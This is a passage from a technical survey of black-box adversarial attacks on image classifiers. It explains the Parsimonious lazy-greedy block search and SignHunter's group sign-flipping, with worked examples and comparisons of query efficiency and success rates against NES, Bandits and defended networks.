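Moon and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment on 100 random CIFAR-10 images, using the same adversarially trained network and budget of 8 as in their histogram. They compared the final loss of white-box PGD with that of two discrete methods that use no gradients. Greedy insertion, which only adds the element with the largest gain, reached losses comparable to PGD's. Local search, which can also remove elements, reached slightly higher losses. On these images, then, restricting the attack to vertices did not make it weaker than PGD, which can also search inside the box, and traps like those in the three-class example did little harm.

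The setting was favourable, because Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found that gradient signs hardly change along the path of an attack on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. These networks are therefore close to the linear case, where one flip per element is enough. PGD's loss is also only a lower bound on the highest loss a perturbation could reach. The evidence for ordinary networks is less direct. The full attack fooled a normally trained Inception v3 on 98.5% of ImageNet images at ε = 0.05, so nearly all of those images have at least one vertex that fools the network.

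The comparison also leaves out how much computation each method needs. Plain greedy insertion measures the gain of every remaining element before it adds one. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this takes about 3.5 million queries if half the values end up in $S$, while PGD needs 20 gradient computations.

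## The parsimonious attack: greedy search over blocks, from coarse to fine

Moon and colleagues reduce the number of queries greedy search needs per image from millions to a few hundred with two changes. They group neighbouring pixels into blocks that share one sign, and they avoid re-measuring most of the marginal gains after each insertion. Blocks alone aren't enough, because with 192 blocks, plain greedy insertion still needs about 13,900 queries to raise half of them, more than the usual limit of 10,000. Later papers call the full method the Parsimonious attack.

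### Lazy insertion

The attack starts with the set $S$ empty, so every block is at −ε and the whole picture is slightly darker than the original. The attacker measures the loss of this image, then spends one query per block to find how much the loss would rise if that block alone moved to +ε. These gains go into a max-heap, a data structure that keeps its largest entry on top. The attacker then repeats the following steps:

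1. Take the top block off the heap and measure its gain again, this time against the current $S$.
2. If the new gain is positive and at least as large as the next recorded gain, add the block to $S$.
3. If the new gain is at least as large as the next recorded gain but isn't positive, stop.
4. Otherwise, put the block back in the heap with its new gain and take the next one.

The procedure, known as lazy greedy, dates from 1978. It saves queries because most recorded gains are never remeasured, and it relies on those old gains not being too low. *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) explains why they aren't if the function is submodular. The set only grows during insertion, so each old gain was measured on a smaller set contained in the current one. Because returns diminish, the old gain is an upper bound on the current gain. If a block's fresh gain exceeds the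 upper bounds for all other blocks, it also exceeds their true gains, and the attacker can add the block without remeasuring the others.

In a small example with invented numbers, four blocks, A to D, start at −ε with a loss of 1.00. Raising A alone adds 0.50 to the loss, B alone 0.45 and C alone 0.40, while raising D lowers it by 0.10. A partly duplicates the effect of B and C, so once A is raised, raising B adds 0.35 less and raising C adds 0.25 less. The other blocks don't affect each other. This loss function is submodular. The table counts a new query only when $S$ has changed since the attacker last measured the block.

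| Block taken | Recorded gain | Gain now | Next in the heap | What happens | Loss | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | measure the loss and four gains | 1.00 | 5 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | B, 0.45 | add A | 1.50 | 5 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.10 | C, 0.40 | put B back | 1.50 | 6 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.15 | B, 0.10 | add C | 1.65 | 7 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | D, −0.10 | add B | 1.75 | 8 |
| D | −0.10 | −0.10 | none | stop | 1.75 | 9 |

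Plain greedy insertion would have made the same choices with 11 queries: one for the starting loss, then four, three, two and one. Lazy greedy saves only two queries here, but the saving grows with the number of blocks. *A brief note on submodular optimization* (2025) describes the improvement over standard greedy as often massive, with the same approximation guarantee. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, lazy greedy evaluates the function as often as the plain version.

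### Lazy deletion

Insertion alone leaves A in the set, even though adding B and C has made it harmful. Deletion applies the same procedure in reverse to the blocks in $S$, using the change in loss when a block moves back to −ε.

Measuring the three removals takes three queries. Removing A changes the loss by +0.10, removing B by −0.10 and removing C by −0.15. The attacker removes A, and the loss rises to 1.85. B is now at the top of the heap, but remeasuring it gives −0.45, which is below the −0.15 recorded for C, so B goes back into the heap. Remeasuring C gives −0.40, which is higher than B's value but not positive, so deletion stops after five queries. The old values are again upper bounds if the function is submodular, because each remaining block adds more to the loss as the set shrinks.

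One more query checks {A, D}, the complement of the result, which has a loss of only 1.40. The attacker keeps {B, C}, the best of all 16 sets, after 15 queries. Trying every set would have taken 16 queries, so the search saves only one with four blocks, but the number of sets doubles with each additional block. A real attack would also stop as soon as a query returned a wrong label.

Moon and colleagues run only one round of insertion and deletion, because every further round would spend queries on measuring gains again.

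### When an old gain is too low

Attack losses aren't submodular, as the example with two pixels showed, so a block's old gain can be lower than its current one. Greedy search can still work on such functions. In *Submodlib*, Kaushal, Ramakrishnan and Iyer (2022) give the example of choosing items to maximise the smallest distance between any two. This problem isn't submodular, but a greedy algorithm handles it efficiently. The lazy shortcut is less reliable because it skips measuring some blocks based on a bound that may be wrong.

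This can lead to two errors. The attacker can add a weaker block first because a block whose gain has grown sits too low in the heap, or it can stop too early. Suppose the example had a fifth block, E, with an initial gain of −0.15 that jumps to +0.30 once A, B and C have been inserted. After those three insertions, D comes off the heap with a gain of −0.10. This is higher than the −0.15 recorded for E, so the attacker stops inserting blocks without measuring E again.

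Neither error can make the perturbation worse, since the attacker adds or removes a block only after a query confirms that this raises the loss. Growing gains are also harmless if their order stays the same. On a two-class linear classifier, each helpful flip raises the cross-entropy gains of the remaining helpful blocks but leaves their order unchanged. The top block's fresh gain then exceeds its old one, which was already the largest, so the attacker adds the block at once. Here lazy greedy makes the same choices as plain greedy and needs just one query per insertion, even though the old gains it uses as upper bounds are all too low.

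The full attack also limits how long a false bound can do harm, because the attacker measures gains afresh for each new batch of blocks and again whenever the blocks become smaller. At the next stage, the attacker would reconsider block E as four smaller blocks.

### Splitting the blocks

On ImageNet, the attack builds its perturbation on a grid of 256 × 256 positions in three colour channels, then stretches it to the 299 × 299 pixels of Inception v3 by copying the nearest value. 256 can be halved repeatedly without a remainder. The 192 starting blocks are each 32 positions wide, which is about 37 pixels on the image.

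When the search has gone through all the blocks, it splits each into four. The smaller blocks inherit their parent's sign, so the split doesn't change the image. Insertion then tests the small blocks that are down, deletion tests those that are up, and the cycle repeats with blocks half as wide. On CIFAR-10, where images are 32 pixels wide, the search starts with 192 blocks, each four pixels wide.

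Every block at a given size costs at least one query, either to test raising it or to test lowering it. This sets a minimum on the cost of each stage:

| Block width, ImageNet | Block width, CIFAR-10 | Number of blocks | Minimum queries to finish this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 192 | 192 |
| 16 | 2 | 768 | 960 |
| 8 | 1 | 3,072 | 4,032 |
| 4 | – | 12,288 | 16,320 |

With a limit of 10,000 queries, an attack on ImageNet cannot finish the stage with blocks four positions wide, so it never reaches single pixels, where it would search the full ground set of 268,203 pixel values.

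Moon and colleagues divide the 192 blocks into mini-batches of 64, so that they can start changing the image before measuring every block's gain. They measure the gains in one batch, run lazy insertion and then lazy deletion on it, and carry the result into the next batch. A batch takes at least 128 queries if half of its blocks end up raised: 64 for the first gains, 32 for re-measuring during insertion and 32 for testing removals. At that rate, the first pass over the image's three batches takes at least 384 queries.

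In the untargeted ImageNet experiment, the median successful attack took 237 queries. On the same assumption, it ended during the second of the three batches. If very few blocks were raised in each batch, the attack would get further in 237 queries, but still only just past the 192 needed for the first gains. The finer blocks therefore contributed little or nothing to about half of the successful attacks. Hard images raise the mean to 722 queries.

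### Results against NES, Bandits and PGD

Moon and colleagues compared their attack with NES and Bandits in three settings, all with an ℓ∞ constraint and only on images that the network had classified correctly:

- CIFAR-10, untargeted: 1,000 images, ε = 8/255, at most 20,000 queries, against a wide residual network that Mądry's group had adversarially trained.
- ImageNet, untargeted: 10,000 images, ε = 0.05, at most 10,000 queries, against a normally trained Inception v3.
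- ImageNet, targeted: 1,000 images, ε = 0.05, at most 100,000 queries, against the same Inception v3. Each image had one randomly chosen target class, the same for every attack.

The mean and median cover successful attacks only, and the last column covers only the images that NES fooled.

| Setting | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean on images NES fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
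| CIFAR-10 | NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 900 | 2,872 |
| | Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 459 | 520 |
| | Parsimonious | 48.0% | 1,261 | 356 | 247 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | NES | 80.3% | 1,660 | 900 | 1,660 |
| | Bandits | 94.9% | 1,030 | 286 | 603 |
| | Parsimonious | 98.5% | 722 | 237 | 376 |
| ImageNet, targeted | NES | 99.7% | 16,284 | 12,650 | 16,284 |
| | Bandits | 92.3% | 26,421 | 18,642 | 26,421 |
| | Parsimonious | 99.9% | 7,485 | 5,373 | 7,371 |

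Parsimonious has the highest success rate and the lowest query counts in all three settings. On CIFAR-10, its mean query count is 33% lower than that of Bandits, and 53% lower on the images that NES fooled. If each failure counts as the full budget of 20,000 queries, the means become about 11,000 for Parsimonious and 13,000 for Bandits, a reduction of only 15%, because both attacks use most of their queries on images they fail to fool. On ImageNet, where failures are rare, the same correction increases the difference from 30% to 42%, with means of 861 queries for Parsimonious and 1,487 for Bandits.

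White-box PGD succeeded on 47.2% of the CIFAR-10 images, 99.9% of the untargeted ImageNet images and 100% of the targeted ones. Moon and colleagues present it as an upper bound, but on CIFAR-10 their own attack succeeded on eight more images, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. PGD ran for only 20 steps, and a white-box attacker with more steps or several random starting points might well have succeeded on those eight images and others. The result is still impressive for an attack without gradients, though their attack used an average of 1,261 queries, while PGD computed 20 gradients.

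Targeted attacks take about ten times as many queries as untargeted ones. The parsimonious attack's median of 5,373 queries probably falls in the stage with blocks eight or four positions wide, so the finer blocks do contribute here. Bandits performs worse than NES in this setting. Its inventors had reported no targeted results, so Moon and colleagues tuned it themselves, trying 20 combinations of its two learning rates and leaving the other settings at their untargeted values. Bandits may therefore have done worse than it could have, which makes the comparison with NES safer. NES needed 16,284 queries on average, and the parsimonious attack needed 7,485.

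The ranking can also change at very low query limits. Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, stopped every attack after 200 queries and tested three normally trained ImageNet networks at ε = 0.05. Parsimonious fooled 72% of images on ResNet-50, against 57% for Bandits, and 71% on Inception v3, against 66%. On VGG16 it fell slightly behind, with 60% against 62%. (The Inception figure is higher than a median of 237 would suggest, but Shukla and colleagues attacked the copy distributed with PyTorch, while Moon and colleagues attacked TensorFlow's.)

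Bandits was also much faster on the images it did fool, with a median of 16 to 20 queries compared with 73 or 74 for Parsimonious. The difference comes from the first batch. Parsimonious uses 65 queries to measure the starting loss and the first 64 gains before it keeps any change, and a median of 73 means that half of these quick successes needed at most about eight more. Bandits changes the image after every two queries. Parsimonious with batches of 64 is therefore unsuitable for an attacker limited to 50 queries. Shukla and colleagues' own attack, which chooses each query using a statistical model fitted to the losses seen so far, did better than both at this limit. It fooled 82% of images on Inception v3 with a mean of 13 queries.

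### Smaller perturbation budgets

At ε = 0.05 the attacks succeed on nearly every image, so their success rates can't differ much. Moon and colleagues repeated the untargeted ImageNet experiment at two smaller budgets, again with at most 10,000 queries. The percentages in brackets show how many fewer queries Parsimonious used than Bandits.

| ε | Success rate: Parsimonious, Bandits, NES | Mean queries: Parsimonious, Bandits | Mean on images NES fooled: Parsimonious, Bandits |
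|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.3%, 72.4%, 48.2% | 2,141, 2,318 (8%) | 852, 1,052 (19%) |
| 0.03 | 95.9%, 91.3%, 74.8% | 1,129, 1,382 (18%) | 537, 774 (31%) |
| 0.05 | 98.5%, 94.9%, 80.3% | 722, 1,030 (30%) | 376, 603 (38%) |

As ε shrinks, Parsimonious's lead over Bandits in success rate grows from 3.6 to 8.9 percentage points, while its saving in queries falls from 30% to 8%. Only part of this fall occurs because Parsimonious succeeds on more of the hard images, which raises its mean query count. The saving also halves on the images where NES succeeds, where this effect is much weaker, and it falls from 42% to 19% if every failure counts as 10,000 queries. On the images where NES succeeds, Parsimonious uses about three quarters fewer queries than NES at all three values of ε.

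The coarse blocks are a likely explanation. At ε = 0.05, half of the successful attacks end during the first pass, when each query tests a large part of the image. At ε = 0.01, the median rises to 1,249 queries, more than the minimum for the first two stages together. The attack then spends more of its queries on small blocks. Each stage has four times as many blocks as the one before, and each block changes the loss less.

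White-box PGD still succeeded on 99.5% of images at ε = 0.01. At least 18% of the images therefore have an adversarial example within that perturbation limit that Parsimonious failed to find in 10,000 queries. Some of those failures may come from searching only vertices or from getting stuck in local optima, but the query limit alone would be enough to cause many of them.

### Sensitivity to settings

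A discrete attack has no learning rate, momentum or probe size. Moon and colleagues count the initial block width as their only hyperparameter. On the untargeted ImageNet task, they tested their parsimonious attack with widths of 32, 64 and 128, and Bandits with all 27 combinations of three values each for the exploration parameter, probe size and tile setting. The parsimonious attack kept a high success rate at every width, while Bandits varied more in both success rate and mean number of queries.

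The two sweeps weren't equally demanding. The block width varied by a factor of four, but the exploration parameter and the probe size each varied by a factor of 100, a range wide enough that some combinations were bound to be bad. Moon and colleagues also chose a batch size of 64 and a single round of local search, and didn't vary either. The results at 200 queries suggest that the batch size matters when the query limit is low.

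*DeepSearch* (Zhang, Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) provides an independent test of block width. Its attack borrows the splitting of blocks from Moon and colleagues but uses a simpler search. On Inception v3, the success rate stayed between 99.1% and 99.4% as the initial width varied from 8 to 128. The mean number of queries was 765 at a width of 8, 533 at 32 and 580 at 128. Starting too coarse therefore adds few queries, because the attack soon splits the blocks anyway, while starting too fine adds more. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the attack averaged 2,292 queries when it started from single pixels and 963 when it started from 4 × 4 blocks, with the same success rate of 47.7%.

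### Tuned baselines, reruns and newer networks

Moon and colleagues chose many of the settings for the attacks they were trying to beat, a common weakness of such comparisons. This weakness is small for the untargeted test at ε = 0.05. Ilyas and colleagues, who developed Bandits, supplied its settings. Both baselines also came within 2.5 percentage points of the success rates that Ilyas and colleagues had reported, and used slightly fewer queries than in those earlier results.

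The results at smaller budgets are less certain. At ε = 0.01, Moon and colleagues searched 81 combinations of settings for Bandits. The best values for both learning rates and the probe size were at the edge of the ranges they tried, so better values may lie outside those ranges. The same is true of the learning rate and probe size for NES. A wider search could reduce the parsimonious attack's 8.9-point lead over Bandits at this budget.

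Zhang and colleagues reran all three attacks, choosing their own settings for the baselines. On the same CIFAR-10 network, they measured 47.4% success and 1,228 queries for Parsimonious, very close to the original figures. Bandits reached 39.2% with 2,952 queries and NES 30.1% with 4,408, so both baselines needed more queries than in the original paper. On Inception v3, at a perturbation budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), Parsimonious reached 98.3% with 660 queries. Moon and colleagues had reported 95.9% with 1,129 queries at nearly the same budget. They had used only cross-entropy, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept the better of cross-entropy and a margin loss, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The success rate of NES also rose between the two papers, from 74.8% to 90.3%. If the loss and the settings can change the results this much, differences of a few points between attacks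 mean little.

The rerun also casts doubt on the value of the heap. DeepSearch splits blocks in the same way, but it sets each block's sign from a single comparison and never ranks the blocks by gain. It needed fewer queries than Parsimonious on both networks, with a mean of 963 against 1,228 on CIFAR-10 and 561 against 660 on ImageNet, and its success rates were slightly higher. DeepSearch's median was 196 queries on both networks, barely more than one sweep over 192 blocks. If the loss is nearly linear, the order in which the attacker flips the blocks doesn't matter, so lazy greedy gains little from the queries it uses to find the best next block. Most of the efficiency of Parsimonious therefore seems to come from large blocks and full-sized steps of ±ε, and less from submodular optimisation.

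The original experiments used Inception v3, from 2015, and a CIFAR-10 network from 2017. Defended networks have improved since then. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of such models, several CIFAR-10 entries from 2024 combine accuracies of 92% to 95% with robust accuracies of about 68% to 70%. The strongest attacks there fool these networks on 25% to 30% of the images they classify correctly, while the parsimonious attack fooled the 2017 network on 48%.

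*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) tests Parsimonious and several other discrete attacks on 19 newer ImageNet networks, including vision transformers, with 5,000 images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. It counts images that a network misclassified before the attack as successes, which inflates every success rate but doesn't affect the order of the attacks. With 1,000 queries, Parsimonious did better than three other existing attacks, including Square Attack, on 16 of the 19 networks and tied for first place on one more. Its leads were mostly below one percentage point. The paper's own method beat Parsimonious on all 19 networks. It replaces square blocks with patches that follow the colours of the image and flips them in random order.

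The one large gap among the older attacks appeared on a normally trained ResNet-50, where Parsimonious reached 72.0% after 1,000 queries and Square Attack reached 84.6%. After 100 queries the figures were 33.9% and 47.6%, which is consistent with the slow start that batches of 64 cause. On the original Inception v3, also normally trained, Andriushchenko and colleagues report a mean of 197 queries for Square Attack, against 722 for Parsimonious.

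## Finding the signs by flipping groups of pixels

The parsimonious attack uses many of its queries to rank blocks, and DeepSearch's results suggest that the ranking helps little. SignHunter, another attack from 2019, does not rank blocks. It flips the signs of a large group of pixel values at once, keeps the flip unless the loss falls, and moves on to the next group. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) presents it as a way to estimate the signs of the gradient without the magnitudes, and proves that it finds every sign if the loss is close enough to linear. On real networks, the attack usually succeeds long before it has found every sign.

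### The procedure

The attacker writes the image's $n$ pixel values as one long list and gives each a starting sign, for example +1 throughout. One query measures the loss when every value moves by ε in the direction of its sign. The search then runs as follows:

1. Flip all $n$ signs and query again. Keep the flip if the loss is at least as high as the best so far, and otherwise undo it.
2. Do the same with the first half of the list, then with the second half.
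3. Continue with quarters, eighths and so on, down to single values.
4. If the classifier is still right, start again from the changed image.

The attack stops as soon as a query returns a wrong label. The attacker chooses only the starting signs, because every probe uses the full budget ε.

The table shows the search step by step on eight pixel values with an invented linear loss. Raising each value by ε changes the loss by +4, +2, −2, −1, −3, −2, +1 and −3 respectively, and lowering it by ε has the opposite effect. The best signs are therefore + + − − − − + −, which together raise the loss by 18.

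| Query | Values flipped | Change in loss from the clean image | Decision | Signs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | −4 | | + + + + + + + + |
| 2 | 1–8 | +4 | keep | − − − − − − − − |
| 3 | 1–4 | +10 | keep | + + + + − − − − |
| 4 | 5–8 | −4 | undo | + + + + − − − − |
| 5 | 1–2 | −2 | undo | + + + + − − − − |
| 6 | 3–4 | +16 | keep | + + − − − − − − |
| 7 | 5–6 | +6 | undo | + + − − − − − − |
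| 8 | 7–8 | +12 | undo | + + − − − − − − |
| 9–14 | 1 to 6, one at a time | +8 to +14 | undo each | + + − − − − − − |
| 15 | 7 | +18 | keep | + + − − − − + − |
| 16 | 8 | +12 | undo | + + − − − − + − |

Flipping the eight values one at a time from the same start would have found the best signs in nine queries, so SignHunter takes longer to finish, but it makes faster progress early on. If a rise of 10 is enough to fool the classifier, SignHunter succeeds on the third query and the one-at-a-time search on the seventh.

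### A weighted vote in each group

When the loss is linear, with $g_i$ for the gradient at value $i$ and $s_i$ for its current sign, flipping the signs in a group $B$ changes the loss by

$$-2\epsilon\sum_{i\in B}s_i g_i \;=\; 2\epsilon\Big(\sum_{\text{wrong } i\in B}|g_i|-\sum_{\text{right } i\in B}|g_i|\Big).$$

A sign is "right" here if it matches the gradient's. Flipping the group raises the loss when its wrong signs have more total weight than its right ones, with each pixel value weighted by $|g_i|$. As with single flips on a linear classifier, the signs outside the group don't affect the change in loss, a property that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly call separability.

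The guarantee follows from the last pass, which tests each value alone. No other values affect the result, so each sign comes out right, and the attacker ends with the same perturbation as FGSM. The theorem's upper bound is $2^{\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+1}$ queries, which is $2n$ when $n$ is a power of two. For a full Inception v3 image, $n$ is 268,203, just above a power of two, so the bound is 1,048,576 queries, nearly $4n$. Much of the excess over $2n$ comes from groups that rounding leaves empty, and an attacker who skips them needs about 600,000 queries.

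The guarantee does little to explain why the attack is fast, because flipping signs one at a time gives the same result in $n+1$ queries, as Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly acknowledge. They argue for flipping groups with an extreme case in which all gradient entries have the same size and the starting signs are right in the first half of the list and wrong in the second. SignHunter then needs three queries to correct every sign, however long the list is.

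That case is favourable because the wrong signs are clustered. After about 1,000 queries on an Inception v3 image, each group contains 524 values. If right and wrong signs are instead scattered at random, again with equal magnitudes, the majority in a group typically outnumbers the minority by only about 18. Voting then gets 51.7% of the signs right, the same share as an NES estimate from 1,000 queries would. Under these assumptions, flipping groups has no advantage over probing random directions.

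Real gradients are more helpful because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar ones, but the attacker benefits only if the starting signs are also all the same. If they were random, flipping a group would correct some neighbours' signs and make others wrong, and the effects on the loss would tend to cancel. SignHunter's pseudocode draws the starting signs at random but gives all ones as an example, which is the better choice for images.

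The shape of the groups matters for the same reason. SignHunter divides the image as a flat list of values. If the list stores the image row by row, with each pixel's three colours side by side, a group of 524 values covers a strip one pixel high and a little over half a row long. Such a strip can easily cross an edge in the image where the gradient changes sign. Right and wrong signs in the group then offset each other and the query yields little, which Liu and colleagues call "gain cancellation". Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly themselves ask whether groups that follow the content of the image would work better than equal cuts.

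### A lower bound from a guessing game

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly motivate the focus on signs with a guessing game. One player hides a list of $n$ signs. The other proposes a list and learns only how many of its signs are wrong, which is the Hamming distance between the two lists. Each answer is one of $n+1$ numbers, so $m$ answers can tell apart at most $(n+1)^m$ lists. Since there are $2^n$ possible lists, the guesser needs

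$$m\ \ge\ \frac{n}{\log_2(n+1)} .$$

For $n$ = 268,203, the logarithm is about 18.03 and the bound is about 14,900 queries. This is far below the 268,204 queries that one-sided differences need for a full gradient, but still above the usual limit of 10,000. The bound is a minimum, since no strategy can always recover all the signs with fewer queries, although the paper's introduction describes it as something that the sign view "guarantees". The paper proves that $n$ queries are sufficient. The Hamming distance is a linear function of the hidden signs, so $n$ independent proposals give a system of equations with one solution.

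An attacker can't play this game with a classifier, because the loss doesn't give the number of wrong signs. For a linear loss, a query gives the total magnitude of the gradient entries with right signs minus the total for those with wrong signs. If three entries have magnitudes 5, 1 and 1, an error on the first gives 1 + 1 − 5 = −3, while errors on both of the others give 5 − 1 − 1 = +3, so the list with fewer errors gets the worse score. Converting the loss into a Hamming distance requires the average magnitude of the entries with right signs and of those with wrong signs, and the attacker knows neither.

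Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tried estimating these averages from a sample of single flips. On a toy problem with 80 signs, they sampled 20 magnitudes and then ran a known strategy for the guessing game. When all magnitudes were equal, the strategy found the hidden list after 22 queries. With two different magnitudes, it took 51 queries and returned a list with four errors. They found that gradient magnitudes on real networks are fairly concentrated, with exceptions, but the toy problem was far more regular than any network. They chose SignHunter for their attacks.

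The bound doesn't restrict attackers who can see the loss either, because a loss can take many more than $n+1$ values. If an attacker knew that four entries had magnitudes 1, 2, 4 and 8, one exact loss difference would reveal all four signs.

### How many signs an attack needs

SignHunter averages 579 queries on ImageNet, about a twenty-fifth of the 14,900-query bound. The bound is for finding every sign, but an attack can succeed with many of them wrong. To measure how many, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly extended Ilyas and colleagues' test of FGSM with corrupted gradients, under the name "noisy" FGSM. In one version they gave the correct sign to randomly chosen values, and in the other to the values with the largest gradient magnitudes.

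They used 1,000 images each from MNIST (28 × 28 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and counted only those that the networks had classified correctly. The ℓ∞ budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 12/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. On each dataset, correct signs for the top 30% of values fooled the network on about 70% of images, the finding that Liu and colleagues cite.

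If the signs of the largest 30% of gradient entries are correct and the other 70% are set by coin flips, about 65% of all signs are correct. The signs of larger entries have more effect on the loss. If the gradient entries followed a bell curve, the top 30% by size would account for about 58% of the increase that FGSM achieves on a linear loss, and the random signs would contribute nothing on average.

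This explains how an attack can succeed far below the bound, but not how it finds the important signs. The experiment used the true gradient to choose them, which a black-box attacker can't do. SignHunter partly makes up for this, because the largest gradient entries in a group have the most influence on whether the attacker keeps a flip.

### Results on undefended networks

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compared SignHunter with NES, Bandits and ZO-SignSGD, another gradient estimation attack, on normally trained networks. Each attack had 10,000 queries per image and the same three ℓ∞ budgets as in the noisy FGSM experiment. The table gives each attack's success rate and the mean number of queries it used when it succeeded.

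| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (Inception v3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 100%, 11 | 93%, 121 | 98%, 579 |
| NES | 37%, 235 | 63%, 313 | 74%, 1,536 |
| ZO-SignSGD | 37%, 157 | 63%, 161 | 77%, 1,055 |
| Bandits | 32%, 328 | 5%, 432 | 93%, 1,010 |

The mean number of queries for MNIST is 11.06 in the detailed results and 12 in the text. The conference version, *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2020), also reports averages of 12 queries for MNIST and 579 for ImageNet.

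Twelve queries is less remarkable given that the budget on MNIST is 30% of the whole brightness range. An attack that ends on the eleventh query has only divided the list into eighths, which are bands three and a half rows high if the list runs row by row. The undefended network evidently fails when a few broad stripes of the picture become much lighter or darker.

The baselines on the two smaller data sets look badly tuned. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly first tried the published settings, found them unsatisfactory, and chose new ones using an artificial loss function, the negative squared distance from a uniform grey image. Settings that suit this smooth function may not suit a neural network. In their tests, Bandits fooled only 5% of CIFAR-10 images on an undefended network with a budget of 12/255, whereas Moon and colleagues had reached 38.6% with it on an adversarially trained network with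 a smaller budget of 8/255.

This affects the paper's headline claim that SignHunter fails 3.8 times less often than its competitors. The figure matches the result of comparing SignHunter with the best baseline in each of six settings. Three of those settings use the ℓ2 norm, where SignHunter is weaker. MNIST and CIFAR-10 account for more than 90% of the baselines' failures in that comparison.

The ImageNet results are more trustworthy, because NES and Bandits perform much as they did in Moon and colleagues' paper. SignHunter's mean is 20% lower than the parsimonious attack's 722 queries in that paper's matching test, at nearly the same success rate, although the two papers used different images. An attack with no heap, no gains to remember and groups that ignore the image's two dimensions thus did at least as well as lazy greedy search over square blocks. (Square Attack has since needed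 fewer queries than either.)

### Results on defended networks

Mądry's group had trained networks adversarially on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and invited others to attack them in two public challenges. Attackers had no access to the networks at first, and Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly still treated them as black boxes after their release. They allowed 5,000 queries for each of 10,000 test images, with perturbation budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table compares the networks' accuracy under different attacks as of February 2019.

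| Attack | MNIST challenge | CIFAR-10 challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier black-box entry | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| SignHunter | 91.47% | 47.16% |
| PGD with the true gradient | 89.71% | 45.71% |
| Best white-box attack | 88.56% | 44.71% |

In both challenges, SignHunter reduced the target's accuracy more than any other black-box attack, with an average of 233 queries per successful attack on MNIST and 569 on CIFAR-10. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly point out that the earlier entries didn't query the target. Those entries built adversarial examples on other networks and relied on the target making the same mistakes. SignHunter's lead over them therefore shows mainly how much access to the target's scores helps an attack.

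The comparison with white-box attacks is a harder test. On CIFAR-10, SignHunter came within 1.5 percentage points of PGD with 20 steps and ten random starts. PGD used 200 gradient computations per image. SignHunter had no access to the gradient, but it had 25 times as many evaluations.

For ImageNet, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked an Inception v3 network trained partly on adversarial examples made on other networks. This defence, ensemble adversarial training, is designed to stop attacks that transfer from a surrogate model. At a perturbation budget of 0.0625, the strongest transferred attack in the defence's original evaluation raised the network's error rate to 33.4%. SignHunter raised it to 40.61% after 20 queries and 90.75% after 1,000.

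Those error rates include the 26.73% of images that the network misclassified before the attack. SignHunter fooled it on about 19% of the rest within 20 queries and about 87% within 1,000. After 20 queries the search has only got down to flipping sixteenths of the list, which are again broad bands. The network's defence against transferred perturbations evidently did little to stop an attacker who could read its scores.

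### Is this gradient estimation?

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly call their method sign-based gradient estimation but also describe it as binary optimisation. In the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Fast and efficient black-box testing for AI cybersecurity*, they say they started with the full gradient, then asked whether its signs alone would be easier to find, which turned a continuous problem into a discrete one.

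Later papers disagree about how to classify the attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues group it with the parsimonious attack, as a local search over the corners of the ℓ∞ box on a progressively finer grid. They mention estimating gradient signs only as its motivation. Zheng and colleagues list it under gradient estimation, with NES and Bandits, and place the parsimonious attack under random search, although its choices are greedy.

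The distinction between search and gradient estimation is unclear for RayS, a label-only attack that also flips halves, quarters and smaller groups of signs. RayS keeps a flip if the image then needs a smaller perturbation to change the label. Zheng and colleagues class it as random search. Liu and colleagues describe it as a discrete search that doesn't explicitly estimate the gradient, but they also prove that it approximates the gradient's signs if its errors in choosing groups stay small.

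The algorithm itself supports the discrete reading. SignHunter's formula for the slope in a direction $q$ is

$$\frac{L(x+\epsilon q)-L(x)}{\epsilon}.$$

ZOO and NES use small probes, but SignHunter uses the full budget ε, so each probe is itself a candidate adversarial example. During a pass, $L(x)$ and ε are the same for every $q$, so subtracting $L(x)$ and dividing by ε doesn't change which candidate is best. The attacker could skip both steps and compare the losses of vertices directly. SignHunter is therefore a discrete search by the definition used here, while the gradient explains why it works so well when the loss is nearly linear.

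The two readings can give different answers when the loss is nonlinear. Suppose that raising one pixel value slightly lowers the loss, but raising it by the full ε increases the loss more than lowering it by ε does. The gradient's sign is negative, but SignHunter compares the loss at the two ends and chooses +ε, which is the wrong gradient sign but gives the attacker a higher loss. The guarantee of matching FGSM depends on the loss being close to linear. Within a pass, though, the rule of keeping only flips that don't lower the measured loss works on any network. The difference between the two readings matters most for defences that make the local gradient misleading.

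Thinking of the method as gradient estimation also seems to have introduced a flaw. After a complete pass, SignHunter takes an FGSM step using the signs it has found, then starts probing at distance ε from the new point. A value that is already at +ε and moves down by ε lands in the middle of its range, so the search leaves the vertices. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly conjecture that this is why the loss dipped after roughly every $2n$ queries in the MNIST challenge. They suggest doubling the step to 2ε, which would take each value to the opposite end of its range. An attacker who saw the task as a search over vertices would have done so from the start. The flaw doesn't affect their ImageNet results, because 10,000 queries aren't enough to complete a pass.

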